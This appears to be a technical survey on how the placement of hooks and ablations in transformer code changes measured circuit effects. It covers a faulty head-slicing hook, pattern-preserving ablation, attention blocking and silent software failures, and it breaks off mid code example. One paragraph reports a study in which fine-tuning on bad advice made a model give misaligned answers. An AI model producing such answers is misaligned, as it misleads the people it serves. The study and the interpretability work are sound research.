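# Hook-based and localized interventions in transformer ablation studies: how the place of intervention changes measured circuit effects

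## What hooks, ablations and circuits are

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. In an ablation study of a transformer, a researcher removes or overwrites some of the numbers a trained model computes between prompt and prediction, then measures how the prediction changes. If overwriting one component's output ruins the model's performance on a task, that is evidence that the model uses the component for that task. These experiments supply much of the causal evidence in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what algorithms trained networks have learned.

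A model's weights stay fixed after training, while its activations are computed anew for each input. Most ablations change activations using hooks, which are small functions that the software calls at certain points in the computation. The hypothesis being tested usually concerns a specific part of the model, such as one attention head at one word of the sentence. But what a hook overwrites depends on where it sits in the code, and the easiest place to reach may not match the part in the hypothesis. The order in which a transformer does its arithmetic explains how the two can differ.

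### Inside one transformer block

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often studied in this field, $d$ is 768. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, 12 in GPT-2 small, and each block adds its output to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself, but every component reads from it and adds its result back, so blocks pass information to later blocks through this sum.

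Within a block the steps come in a fixed order, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in full:

1. The block takes a copy of the residual vector at each position and normalizes it: it subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and similar models leave out the subtraction. The stream itself stays as it was.
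2. Each attention head multiplies the normalized vector by three learned matrices of its own, which gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ at every position $i$. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per block, and each of these vectors holds 64 numbers.
3. The head takes the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and divides by the square root of the key's length. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern.
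4. The head averages the values with those weights: $z_{h,i} = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$. This vector is the output of head $h$ at position $i$.
5. The block lays the outputs of all its heads side by side in one long vector. In GPT-2 small that makes 12 × 64 = 768 numbers, of which the first 64 belong to the first head.
6. It multiplies the long vector by the output projection $W_O$ and, in many models, adds a bias $b_O$.
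7. It adds the result to the residual stream.
8. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) normalizes the updated stream, multiplies it by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the outcome to the stream. Attention moves information between positions; the MLP works on each position alone.

After the last block, the model normalizes the activations once more and multiplies them by an unembedding matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

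Most of the trouble with head ablations starts at the output projection. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can cut $W_O$ into blocks, one per head, and rewrite the multiplication as a sum:

$$[z_{1,i}, \dots, z_{H,i}]\, W_O = \sum_{h=1}^{H} z_{h,i} W_O^{h}$$

Vectors are rows here, so each head has its own set of rows in $W_O$, which PyTorch's standard linear layer stores as columns. Mathematically, each head adds a separate term $z_{h,i}W_O^h$ to the stream. Ordinary implementations never compute these terms separately, because one large multiplication is faster. They store the head outputs side by side in a tensor (an array of numbers), and the projection returns only the sum of the heads' contributions.

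### Hooks and ablations

PyTorch, the software library that most of this research runs on, builds a model out of modules. A module can be as small as one matrix multiplication or as large as a whole attention layer. Each has a `forward` function that turns an input into an output, and users can attach functions of their own on either side of it. PyTorch's developers describe a sequence that comes down to this:

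```
call module(input):
    for each pre-hook:
        new = pre_hook(module, input)
        if new is not None: input = new
    output = module.forward(input)
    for each forward hook:
        new = hook(module, input, output)
        if new is not None: output = new
    return output
```

A pre-hook can therefore replace what goes into a module, and a forward hook can replace what comes out. To remove head `h` in GPT-2, a researcher can put a pre-hook on the output projection, which the standard code calls `c_proj`:

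```
def remove_head(module, inputs):
    z = inputs[0].clone()      # example, position, heads side by side
    z[:, :, h*d_head:(h+1)*d_head] = 0
    return (z,)

block.attn.c_proj.register_forward_pre_hook(remove_head)
```

From then on $W_O$ receives zeros where the head's output used to be, until the researcher detaches the hook.

Interpretability libraries make this more convenient. TransformerLens places modules that do nothing at named points inside the model so that hooks can attach there. At `hook_z`, the activation has a separate axis for heads, so the example in TransformerLens' *The Hook System* can remove a head with one line, `activation[:, :, 3, :] = 0`. The first two colons select every example in the batch and every token position, a scope the researcher gets by default because it takes the least code.

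Ablation methods differ in the value they substitute for an activation. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation sets it to its value on a different input. Resample ablation is also called activation patching, especially when the aim is to add information rather than remove it. The choice of value changes the measured effect, and researchers make it for different reasons. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses zeros as a deliberately harsh test of what happens when a group of heads is removed, but notes that the mean is often preferable in controlled settings.

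### Weight edits, retraining and changed inputs

A hook leaves the weights alone, but some hooks have an exact equivalent among weight edits. Write the attention output at position $i$ as

$$o_i = \sum_{g} z_{g,i} W_O^{g} + b_O .$$

Setting $z_{h,i}$ to zero deletes the term for head $h$ and leaves everything else in place. Setting the rows $W_O^h$ to zero deletes the same term at every position, for every input and at every step of text generation, because the model always uses the same $W_O$. The edited model therefore computes exactly what the hooked model computes, provided that the hook also acts at every position and step. Both methods also remove the contribution of the learned bias in GPT-2's value vectors. Zeroing only the head's value matrix would not remove it.

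Mean ablation works out almost as neatly. If a hook replaces $z_{h,i}$ with one fixed vector $m_h$ at all positions, the output becomes

$$o_i = \sum_{g \neq h} z_{g,i} W_O^{g} + \left(b_O + m_h W_O^{h}\right).$$

Mean ablation of a head is equivalent to zeroing the head's rows in $W_O$ and adding a constant, $m_h W_O^h$, to the bias, where $m_h$ is the head's mean output. Llama and several other recent models have no attention bias, so the edit would have to add one. Suppose a block has two heads that output one number each, 2 and 3, and that $W_O$ has rows (1, 4) and (5, −1), with no bias. The block writes 2·(1, 4) + 3·(5, −1) = (17, 5) to the stream. Zeroing either the first head's output or its row in $W_O$ changes this to (15, −3). If the first head's mean output is 1, mean ablation gives (16, 1), which is (15, −3) plus the constant (1, 4).

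The same algebra covers some interventions that remove nothing. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) make a model's answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector to the outputs of selected heads, just before the projection. After the projection, this adds the same constant at every position where the hook applies it, so a hook that applied it at every position would be equivalent to a change in bias.

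A hook and a weight edit are no longer equivalent when the replacement varies or the hook is selective. One bias vector cannot hold a different mean for each position, and no fixed edit can reproduce resample ablation with a fresh donor for each prompt. A hook can also act only on the last token, only on prompts of one type, or on the prompt but not the generated text, whereas an edited row of $W_O$ acts whenever the model uses the matrix. In looped models, which send the activations through the same weights several times, a hook can remove a head from one pass and leave it in another. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) ablates single applications of a head in this way. For learned changes, *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) finds that activation changes match weight updates only when the modification is global, so its method intervenes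 at every layer.

Pruning deletes a head's weights. Unless the model is trained afterwards, its predictions match those of the zero-ablated model, but it runs faster. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) pruned half the attention heads of BERT, an early language model from Google, and the model processed large batches up to 17.5% faster. Masking the heads gives no such speedup because the model still does all the arithmetic.

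Retraining a model after removing a head differs from ablation alone because the remaining weights adapt to the head's absence. If the retrained model does well, a network can learn the task without that head, but the original network may still have relied on it. Some methods mix the question of what a network can learn to do without with the question of what the original network used. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes a 2019 technique by Voita and colleagues that learns a mask for every head during training, with a penalty that pushes the model towards using fewer heads. The heads that remain are the ones the model needs after training with that penalty.

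One can also change the prompt instead of the model's internals. Ferrando and colleagues describe the simplest version, which deletes one input token and records how far the probability of the predicted word falls. This measures how much the token matters but cannot show which heads carried its influence, because the deletion alters the activations of every component that would have received information from it, directly or through other components.

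### From pruned heads to circuits

Researchers began ablating attention heads because attention patterns did not reliably explain a model's predictions. The patterns show which words a head weights most, and early studies often read them as explanations. By 2019, as Kadem and Zheng recount, several groups had shown that drastically altering the patterns could leave a model's predictions unchanged, and that heavily weighted words often mattered little.

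Michel and colleagues ablated attention heads in a trained English-to-French translation model. They multiplied each head's term in the attention sum by a mask variable, set one mask to zero at a time, and re-scored the model. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder (the half that reads the source sentence), only 8 changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount when removed, and 4 of those 8 changes were improvements. Some layers still worked with only one head, but reducing the last layer that connects encoder and decoder to one head lowered BLEU, the standard translation score, by more than 13 points from about 36. They concluded that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model". That qualification matters because a head may perform a function in the intact model even if other heads can take over when it is removed.

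The next step was causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for splitting a cause's effect into the part that runs through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied it to gender bias. One prompt was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "was caring" and "was screaming" as possible continuations. The total effect is the shift in the ratio of their probabilities when "she" is changed to "he". To find the part that runs through one head, Vig and colleagues kept "she" in the prompt but gave the head the attention weights it would have had with "he". In GPT-2 small, doing this to 10 well-chosen heads matched the effect of doing it to all 144. This is activation patching under another name, but at a different site from the one Michel and colleagues used.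 Vig and colleagues replaced the attention pattern (step 3 in the list above) and let the head compute its output from the original values.

Earlier work had listed important heads, and Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) then explained how heads work together in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Their test case, now the standard one, is indirect object identification (IOI). For example, "Mary" is the correct next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored GPT-2 small by its logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary" over "John", and the model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of cases. Because the logit difference changes gradually,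 it can reveal damage even when the model still picks "Mary", as when an ablation cuts it from 3.56 to 1.

A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues found heads that match these steps. Some detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Others, at the end of the sentence, steer attention away from that name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. Together with several supporting groups, they make up a circuit of 26 heads. If the model is a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the connections between them, a circuit in this sense is the subgraph said to produce the behaviour. The term first referred to connections between features, which are interpretable properties of the input that a network encodes. Later work extended it to whole components such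 as heads, as Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*.

Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely its behaviour matches the full model's. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact and replaced the attention heads outside the circuit with their means over sentences containing three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit retained 87% of the full model's performance, a figure that depends in part on the replacement they chose. Their nodes were also smaller than the whole heads studied three years earlier. Each node was a head at a particular token position, and the circuit comprised 1.1%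 of all such pairs.

### "Hook-based" and "localized"

"Hook-based" describes how a researcher carries out an intervention and "localized" describes how much of the model it touches, so an intervention can be both. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) includes the truthfulness method of Li and colleagues as a baseline and implements it with a hook on the input of the output projection. The hook changes a few selected heads, at the last token position only. Zeroing a head's rows in $W_O$ involves no hook, and it affects only that head, but at every position and on every input.

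"Local" is therefore ambiguous unless one says along which dimension. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) switches off selected heads during the forward pass and calls the intervention "local and minimal". It is local in the number of heads, but the same mask applies to every test input. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) typically removes three heads, at every token position, by zeroing their outputs before the projection. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) also zeroes selected heads, but only at the final prompt position, and it zeroes each head's contribution after projection, $z_{h,i}W_O^h$. Zeroing $z_{h,i}$ or $z_{h,i}W_O^h$ has the same effect, because either removes the head's contribution. The difference in positions can matter a great deal, but the phrase "ablated attention heads" would accurately describe all three papers without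 specifying it.

Problems arise when the convenient hook changes something different from what the hypothesis describes. Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain head copies "Mary" to the output at the end of the sentence. The one-line hook on `hook_z` silences that head at every word, so it also removes anything useful the head did earlier. It also changes what every later component receives from the head, although the hypothesis concerns only the direct route to the output.

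In a plain PyTorch model, the easiest thing to hook is the whole attention module, but its output has already passed through $W_O$. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) found existing research code that zeroed a head-sized slice of this output. The slice has the right width and the code runs without an error, but each of the slice's 64 numbers mixes the outputs of all twelve heads.

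## Removing one attention head: before or after the output projection

The faulty hook that Huang found is an easy mistake to make because it looks almost identical to a correct one. In GPT-2 it would read:

```
def zero_slice(module, inputs, output):
    out = output[0].clone()      # already multiplied by W_O
    out[:, :, h*d_head:(h+1)*d_head] = 0
    return (out,) + output[1:]

block.attn.register_forward_hook(zero_slice)
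```

The line that writes the zeros is the same as in the pre-hook on `c_proj`, apart from a variable name, but this hook acts after the projection has mixed the heads.

### What a slice of the output contains

The attention block writes $o = \sum_g z_g W_O^g + b_O$ at each position, so a correct removal of head $h$ leaves $o - z_h W_O^h$. The faulty hook zeroes a group of output channels instead. Let $S_h$ be the diagonal matrix with ones at those channels and zeros elsewhere, so that $oS_h$ is the part of the output inside the slice. The hook then leaves $o - oS_h$. Subtracting the correct result from the faulty one gives the error:

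$$z_h W_O^h (I - S_h) \;-\; \sum_{g \neq h} z_g W_O^g S_h \;-\; b_O S_h$$

The first term is everything head $h$ writes outside the slice, which the faulty hook fails to remove. In GPT-2 small the slice covers 64 of 768 channels, so whatever the head writes to the other 704 remains. The second term is the loss of what the other eleven heads wrote inside the slice. The third is part of the bias.

For example, suppose two heads of width 2 have outputs $z = (1, 2 \mid 3, -1)$, and the output projection has no bias and has rows (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Head 1 uses the first two rows and writes 1·(1, 0, 1, 0) + 2·(0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 2, 1, 2). Head 2 uses the last two and writes 3·(1, 1, 0, 0) − 1·(0, 0, 1, 1) = (3, 3, −1, −1).

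| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 writes | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Head 2 writes | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Block output | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| After removing head 1 | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| After zeroing the first two channels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Zeroing the first two channels removes only half of what head 1 wrote. It also removes head 2's contribution to those channels, which was larger than head 1's.

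The faulty hook can change which head looks more important. Correctly removing head 1 changes the block output by a vector of length 3.2, and correctly removing head 2 changes it by one of length 4.5. With the faulty hook, "removing head 1" changes the output by (4, 5, 0, 0), which has length 6.4. "Removing head 2" changes it by only (0, 0, 0, 1), which has length 1, because the two heads cancel in the third channel.

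Testing the whole layer would not reveal the problem, because zeroing all the slices has the same effect as removing all the heads, apart from the bias. Both methods divide up the same total, one by channel and the other by head. For a single head, they agree only if the head writes nothing outside its slice and everything else adds up to zero inside it. Standard training does not push heads to write to separate channels.

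### How far the measured effects differ

Huang tested how much the mistake matters by running both hooks on GPT-2 small with a copying task. Each prompt contained four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to supply the fourth. Huang applied each hook to all 144 heads in turn, using 100 prompts, and recorded how far the log-probability of the fourth word fell, in nats (a fall of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7).

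The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057). Chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.08 in either direction for 144 pairs of unrelated numbers. One might expect a higher correlation, since both hooks act in the same layer for any given head, and some agreement could have arisen just from some layers mattering much more than others.

None of the five heads ranked highest under the faulty hook were among the five with the largest effects under the correct hook. Two random sets of five from the 144 heads would share no heads 84% of the time, so the faulty hook did no better than chance at finding the important heads. The two measurements of a head's effect differed by 0.067 nats on average. That is about a sixth of the average effect of the top five heads on fresh prompts (0.412 nats), although Huang calls the two comparable. The difference is still large compared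 with the average effect of randomly drawn heads, which was 0.029 nats, with positive and negative effects partly cancelling.

Huang repeated the comparison on DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2 with 72 heads, and found a correlation of 0.001 and again no overlap in the top five. Both models belong to the same family, so the correlation could differ in other families. But the algebra applies to any transformer that combines its heads with an output projection.

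Huang took the faulty hook from existing code, and the same slicing appears in at least one other recent paper. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) studies how reasoning before answering affects how well Qwen3 models follow instructions. Its experiments copied the output of an entire attention layer, MLP or block between runs with reasoning switched on and off, and a hook after the projection is suitable for that. But an appendix adds that per-head patches, "when used", divide the projected output into blocks of one head's width. These blocks do not correspond to individual heads, so anyone who reused the method for single heads would patch mixtures of heads. The paper's own results do not depend on this because they concern whole components.

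Qwen3-4B, one of the models in that study, has fewer blocks than heads. It has 32 heads of width 128, but its residual stream has only 2,560 channels, enough for 20 blocks. The slices for the last 12 heads lie beyond the end of the vector, so PyTorch returns an empty slice and the patch does nothing.

### Correct implementations

The usual remedy is to intervene on the input of $W_O$, where the heads' values are still separate. A researcher can also intervene after the projection by removing the head's whole term. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each term a gate that can switch it off, like the masks of Michel and colleagues. Another option is to compute $z_h W_O^h$ separately and subtract it from the block's output. In the example above, this gives the correct result, (4, 5, 0, 1) − (1, 2, 1, 2) = (3, 3, −1, −1).

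With a correct hook, an experiment can distinguish heads within one layer. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) zeroed heads at the input to the output projection in a model's first layer, which has 16 heads. Removing four candidate heads together cut accuracy from 0.843 to 0.151, almost as low as removing all 16 (0.129). Removing four other heads from the same layer left accuracy at 0.847. A hook that removed a small part of every head's output would be unlikely to separate the two groups so clearly.

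The output projection's bias $b_O$ is not part of any head, so a correct head ablation leaves it in place. The faulty hook deletes 64 of its entries in GPT-2 small. Zeroing the attention module's output also differs from removing all of the layer's heads, because it removes $b_O$ from the stream as well. The bias in the value vectors passes through the heads, so removing the heads removes it too.

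Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Qwen3-8B has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so zeroing one key-value head's values disables four query heads. At the input of $W_O$, each query head still has a separate output and its own rows in $W_O$. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches at `hook_z` for this reason. TransformerLens also gives each query head its own copy of the key and value matrices, which a plain PyTorch model does not. Senthil Kumar points out that grouping doesn't affect patches made after the projection. This is true for a whole attention layer, but only because the projection has already summed the heads.

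Code written for GPT-2 may compute a head's width by dividing the width of the residual stream by the number of heads, which is correct for that model. In Qwen3-4B this gives 2,560 / 32 = 80, but the true width is 128. A hook meant for the second head would then zero numbers 81 to 160, which are the last 48 numbers of the first head and the first 32 of the second. Hooks placed this way would not reach the last 12 heads. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) instead take the width from the model's definition. They write the output projection as a matrix with $H d_h$ rows and $d$ columns, where $H$ is the number of query heads and $d_h$ the width of each.

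A safer version of the hook gives heads their own axis before it changes anything:

```
def remove_head(module, inputs):
    z = inputs[0].clone()
    z = z.reshape(*z.shape[:-1], n_heads, d_head)
    z[..., h, :] = 0
    return (z.flatten(-2),)

layer.self_attn.o_proj.register_forward_pre_hook(remove_head)
```

`reshape` raises an error if `n_heads` times `d_head` does not match the width of the tensor. This catches a wrong head width. In Qwen3-4B it would also catch using the projection's output instead of its input, but it would not in GPT-2 or Qwen3-8B, where the two have the same width.

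Huang therefore tests the projection's input directly. One test confirms that the pre-hook zeroes only the requested head's numbers, and another confirms that detaching the hook restores the original output. A third shows that the faulty hook changes the model's logits without changing the projection's input, so a change in the predictions is not evidence that a hook removed the right thing.

A hook at the projection's input can also remove part of a head. Each of the $d_h$ numbers in $z_h$ multiplies one row of $W_O$, so zeroing one number removes that row's contribution. Kadir and colleagues call these numbers neurons and ablate them one by one to look for the part of a model that retrieves an IP address or domain name from the prompt. Whether one neuron is enough to detect such retrievals varies between models. In Qwen3.5-4B, a classifier that read one neuron did as well as one that read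 nine whole heads. In Qwen3-8B, a classifier that read one whole head separated the cases perfectly, but the best neuron in that head scored only 0.665, where 0.5 is chance. These scores measure what a classifier can read from an activation, which may differ from what the model uses.

### Other places to intervene within a head

Zeroing $z_h$ in the right place removes everything the head contributes at once. That contribution has several parts. The head's output depends on where it attends (the weights $a_{ij}$) and on what it picks up there (the values $v_j$). Later heads can then use that output either to decide where to attend or as content to pass on. Researchers have ways to test these parts separately:

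| Intervention | Question it tests |
|---|---|
| Zero the head's output | Does anything the head writes matter? |
| Zero the output but fix every attention pattern | Does the output matter other than by directing later heads' attention? |
| Zero the head's query and key matrices | Does it matter which tokens the head selects? |
| Swap in the pattern or the values from another prompt | Does the difference between the prompts lie in where the head attends or in what it picks up? |
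| Block attention to chosen tokens | Does the head's effect depend on reading those tokens? |

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) introduced the second method, pattern-preserving ablation. The first run leaves the model intact and records every head's attention pattern. The second run zeroes the chosen head's output and forces all heads to use the recorded patterns. Later heads still receive altered values, but their queries and keys no longer have any influence. The method therefore preserves the ablated head's effect on where later heads attend.

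Fixing attention patterns during an ablation can make an important head appear unimportant. Copying tasks like Huang's often involve two heads in different layers, a mechanism that Elhage and colleagues had traced in small models. The earlier head adds information to each token about the token before it. The later one, called an induction head, uses this information to find what followed the current token last time, and copies it. Suppose the earlier head does nothing else. Zeroing its output while letting attention patterns change leaves the induction head unable to find the right token, and copying fails. With fixed patterns, the induction head still attends to the right token, so the earlier head appears unimportant. The induction head appears important under both methods because it writes the answer. The difference between the two results is therefore a rough measure of how much a head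 matters through its effect on later heads' attention.

The two methods sometimes give similar results. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, ablated heads one at a time to see how each affects a model's ability to predict human reading times. They tried both methods, found similar results and reported those from the pattern-preserving method. Some of their models had only one layer, where the methods must agree because there are no later heads. The agreement in their larger models is informative, but only about reading times. It gives little reason to expect agreement in a task that relies on one head influencing where another attends.

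**Disabled selection.** One can also leave a head's output connected but disable its selection of tokens. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) did this to two heads in Pythia-14M, a very small language model, to test whether their attention patterns help the model interpret ambiguous words. It set the heads' query and key matrices to zero. If the queries and keys have no bias, this makes every attention score zero, so the softmax gives equal weight to all the tokens the head can attend to, and the head writes the average of their values. With a bias, the pattern may still vary with position but no longer depends on what the tokens are. A head that contributes a general summary of the context could still function after this change, although zeroing its output would harm the model's performance.

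In a second version, the study replaced the matrices with the same head's matrices from the first step of training. The head then still transforms its input, using realistic but barely trained weights.

Vig and colleagues' gender-bias experiment gave a head the attention weights from another prompt and kept its values. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* does this and also the reverse, replacing the values and keeping the attention weights. Its prompts contain long runs of two symbols, and the model's preference between two answer words shifts with the number of each symbol. A patch scores 1 if it reproduces the whole shift and 0 if it does no better than leaving the model alone. For representative heads in three of the four symbol orders tested, replacing the values scored 0.85 to 0.92, while replacing the attention weights scored 0.12 to 0.35. In the fourth order,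 the scores were 0.61 and 0.72, respectively. These add up to more than 1, so they cannot be read as shares of a single effect.

**Blocked keys.** The narrowest of these interventions stops a head from reading particular tokens. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) compares it with removing the head. One condition masks the rows of $W_O$ belonging to the most induction-like heads, and another blocks only the induction pattern in the same heads. If both do equal damage, the heads' contribution to the task probably depends on that pattern. If removing the heads does more damage, they also contribute in some other way.

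Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, applied the idea token by token to Qwen3-14B. The model read a hospital discharge summary and a list of 5,651 diagnosis codes, then reasoned its way to the codes that applied. At the token where the model settles on a code, Saha Roy removed chosen tokens from one head's softmax. If the head had placed a total weight $A$ on those tokens, each remaining weight becomes

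$$a'_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - A} .$$

Every other head and layer ran as usual. Saha Roy measured how strongly the model preferred the code it had written over the alternatives, and compared the loss from blocking with the loss from replacing the head's entire output with its mean, using a hook at the projection's input. As a control, Saha Roy blocked an equal number of similar tokens elsewhere, such as lines of the code list from other medical areas.

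Head L30H11 (layer 30, head 11) attends to earlier mentions of a similar code when the model is choosing between the two. Blocking those mentions removed all of the head's effect in the median case where the head mattered. Two other heads attend to the part of the code list that contains the chosen code. Blocking those lines removed 70% of the effect of L28H21 but only 33% of the effect of L26H36. The control blocks removed essentially nothing. The two heads placed almost the same share of their attention on these lines (45% and 47%), so attention weights alone would not have predicted the difference.

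Blocking can also do more damage than removing the whole head. Averaged over all cases, blocking lowered L30H11's decision by 0.44 nats, while replacing the head's output with its mean lowered it by 0.27. The likely reason is renormalization. This head placed about a third of its attention on the blocked mentions, so renormalizing raises its other weights by about half. The head then writes a stronger version of what it read from the other tokens, which may do more damage than writing its mean output. Zeroing the blocked tokens' weights after the softmax instead, without rescaling the rest, removes only those tokens' terms from $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$.

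In a further experiment, Saha Roy edited the earlier mention in the model's reasoning, replacing it with a filler, an unrelated code or another code from the same medical area. All three edits lowered the preference for the chosen code, by 1.02 to 1.14 nats on average, with no detectable difference between them. L30H11 acts through those positions, but neither key blocking nor these edits show whether it uses the identity of the code there.

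### A parallel in Mamba-2

The distinction between a component's input and its output also matters outside transformers. Mamba-2 is a language model that replaces attention with a running state updated at every token. A gate in each of its heads controls how strongly the current token changes the state. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, selected heads whose gates respond strongly to the token that marks the start of a text, and intervened on them in two places, in models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. Altering the signal that sets the gate changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats.

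So the gate signal used to single out these heads accounts for little of their effect. Part of the contrast may come from the strength of the intervention. In Mamba-2, Jiang and Zhang's "delta_zero" setting removes only the input-dependent part of the gate signal, and a learned bias keeps the gate working. In the older Mamba-1, the setting with the same name also removes the bias, and it raised the loss on tokens near the start of a text by 1.7 to 3.0 nats.

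## How a hook can fail without an error

Zeroing a slice of the projection's output removes the wrong thing, but it still changes the model. Some other software faults leave the model unchanged while the experiment appears to run normally, so a component can look unimportant because it was never removed. Others change the activations before any hook acts, and a plausible number can then come from an unintended intervention.

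### Hooks that never run

PyTorch runs a module's hooks when code calls the module, as in `module(x)`. Code that calls `module.forward(x)` or multiplies by the module's weights itself skips them. This is especially likely in models that combine two networks. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) intervenes on vision-language-action models, which control robots. Some of these pair a vision-language model with an "expert" network that generates the movements, and in one of them the expert attends to the other network's tokens at every layer. Code that runs two networks in step like this may call the projections inside each block without calling the block itself, in which case a hook on the block would do nothing.

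If a hook is bypassed, the ablation appears to have no effect, which is also what happens when a model can do without the layer. Grant and colleagues zeroed single layers of the expert in the SmolVLA model, and on one set of simulated tasks success averaged 71.0%, against 74.8% for the intact model. A bypassed hook could have given a similar result. But on a set of longer tasks the same intervention cut success from 41.2% to 19.2%, so the hooks were affecting the computation.

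A hook also never runs if the code that attaches it finds no matching module. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) attaches hooks to every module whose name meets a condition, such as containing both "layer" and "output". The standard GPT-2 code names its blocks `h.0`, `h.1` and so on, so this condition would match nothing, and the function would return an empty list without raising an error. Software for training on several GPUs adds wrappers that can also change the names, so Pettyjohn and colleagues remove the wrappers before attaching hooks. Comparing the number of attached hooks with the expected number catches both problems.

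Counting how often a hook runs is a more direct test. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned a model on bad advice while hooks removed a few directions from its residual stream. Without the hooks, 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing the chosen directions reduced this to 0.0%, while removing random ones left it at 27.5%. Hooks that never ran would have given the same result as removing random directions, so Nadaf rejects any run in which the count is zero after the first training step. The count matters most for controls such as the random directions, where no effect is expected.

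A hook can run every time and still change nothing. If it computes a new tensor but doesn't return it, PyTorch keeps the original. Some models pass activations by keyword, and according to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, hooks receive only positional arguments by default. A hook that loops over its inputs would then find none and finish without an error. Researchers can check for these failures by comparing the activation just after the hook with its value in an unhooked run.

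### Hooks that run twice

Gradient checkpointing saves memory during training by discarding activations in the forward pass and recomputing them in the backward pass. Hooks in the recomputed part of the model can run a second time during recomputation. If they do, a hook that adds up activations counts each example twice, and one that takes its next replacement value from a list starts using values meant for other prompts. Researchers can detect the problem by checking whether a hook ran more times than there were forward passes.

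Pettyjohn and colleagues set a flag while activations are recomputed for the backward pass, and their hooks return the output unchanged while it is on. This works for hooks that only read activations. An ablation hook has to replace the activation with the same value in both the original forward pass and the recomputation. Otherwise, the backward pass computes gradients from activations that the forward pass never used.

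Halving the counts would not be a safe fix. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) points out that recomputation can stop early, once it has regenerated the values the backward pass needs. Hooks near the end of the recomputed part may therefore run only once.

### Attention patterns that the model never stores

Many models compute attention with fused kernels, GPU routines that combine the softmax and the weighted average in one operation. These kernels save time and memory by never storing the full attention pattern, so a hook has no tensor to read or replace. If the software computes a separate copy of the pattern for inspection, editing that copy does not change the output.

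The remedy is to switch to an unfused ("eager") implementation and check that it computes the same thing. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) did this for a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between answer options. On 48 inputs, the logits differed from the stock model's by at most 0.00006, and the top answer was always the same. The weights in each row of every head's attention pattern also summed to one, as they should.

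Khan and colleagues moved the names onto the wrong descriptions to see whether the model would follow the name or the description. It followed the name in 66.9% of cases. Blocking attention to the names in four middle layers reduced this to 16.2%, while blocking attention to the question had no effect. The lack of effect is credible because the same code had a large effect when it blocked attention to the names.

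### In-place edits

Saving an activation in PyTorch does not necessarily copy it. In the following code, both hooks refer to the same numbers in memory:

```
def save(module, inputs):
    cache["z"] = inputs[0].detach()      # no copy

def remove_head(module, inputs):
    inputs[0][:, :, h*d_head:(h+1)*d_head] = 0
```

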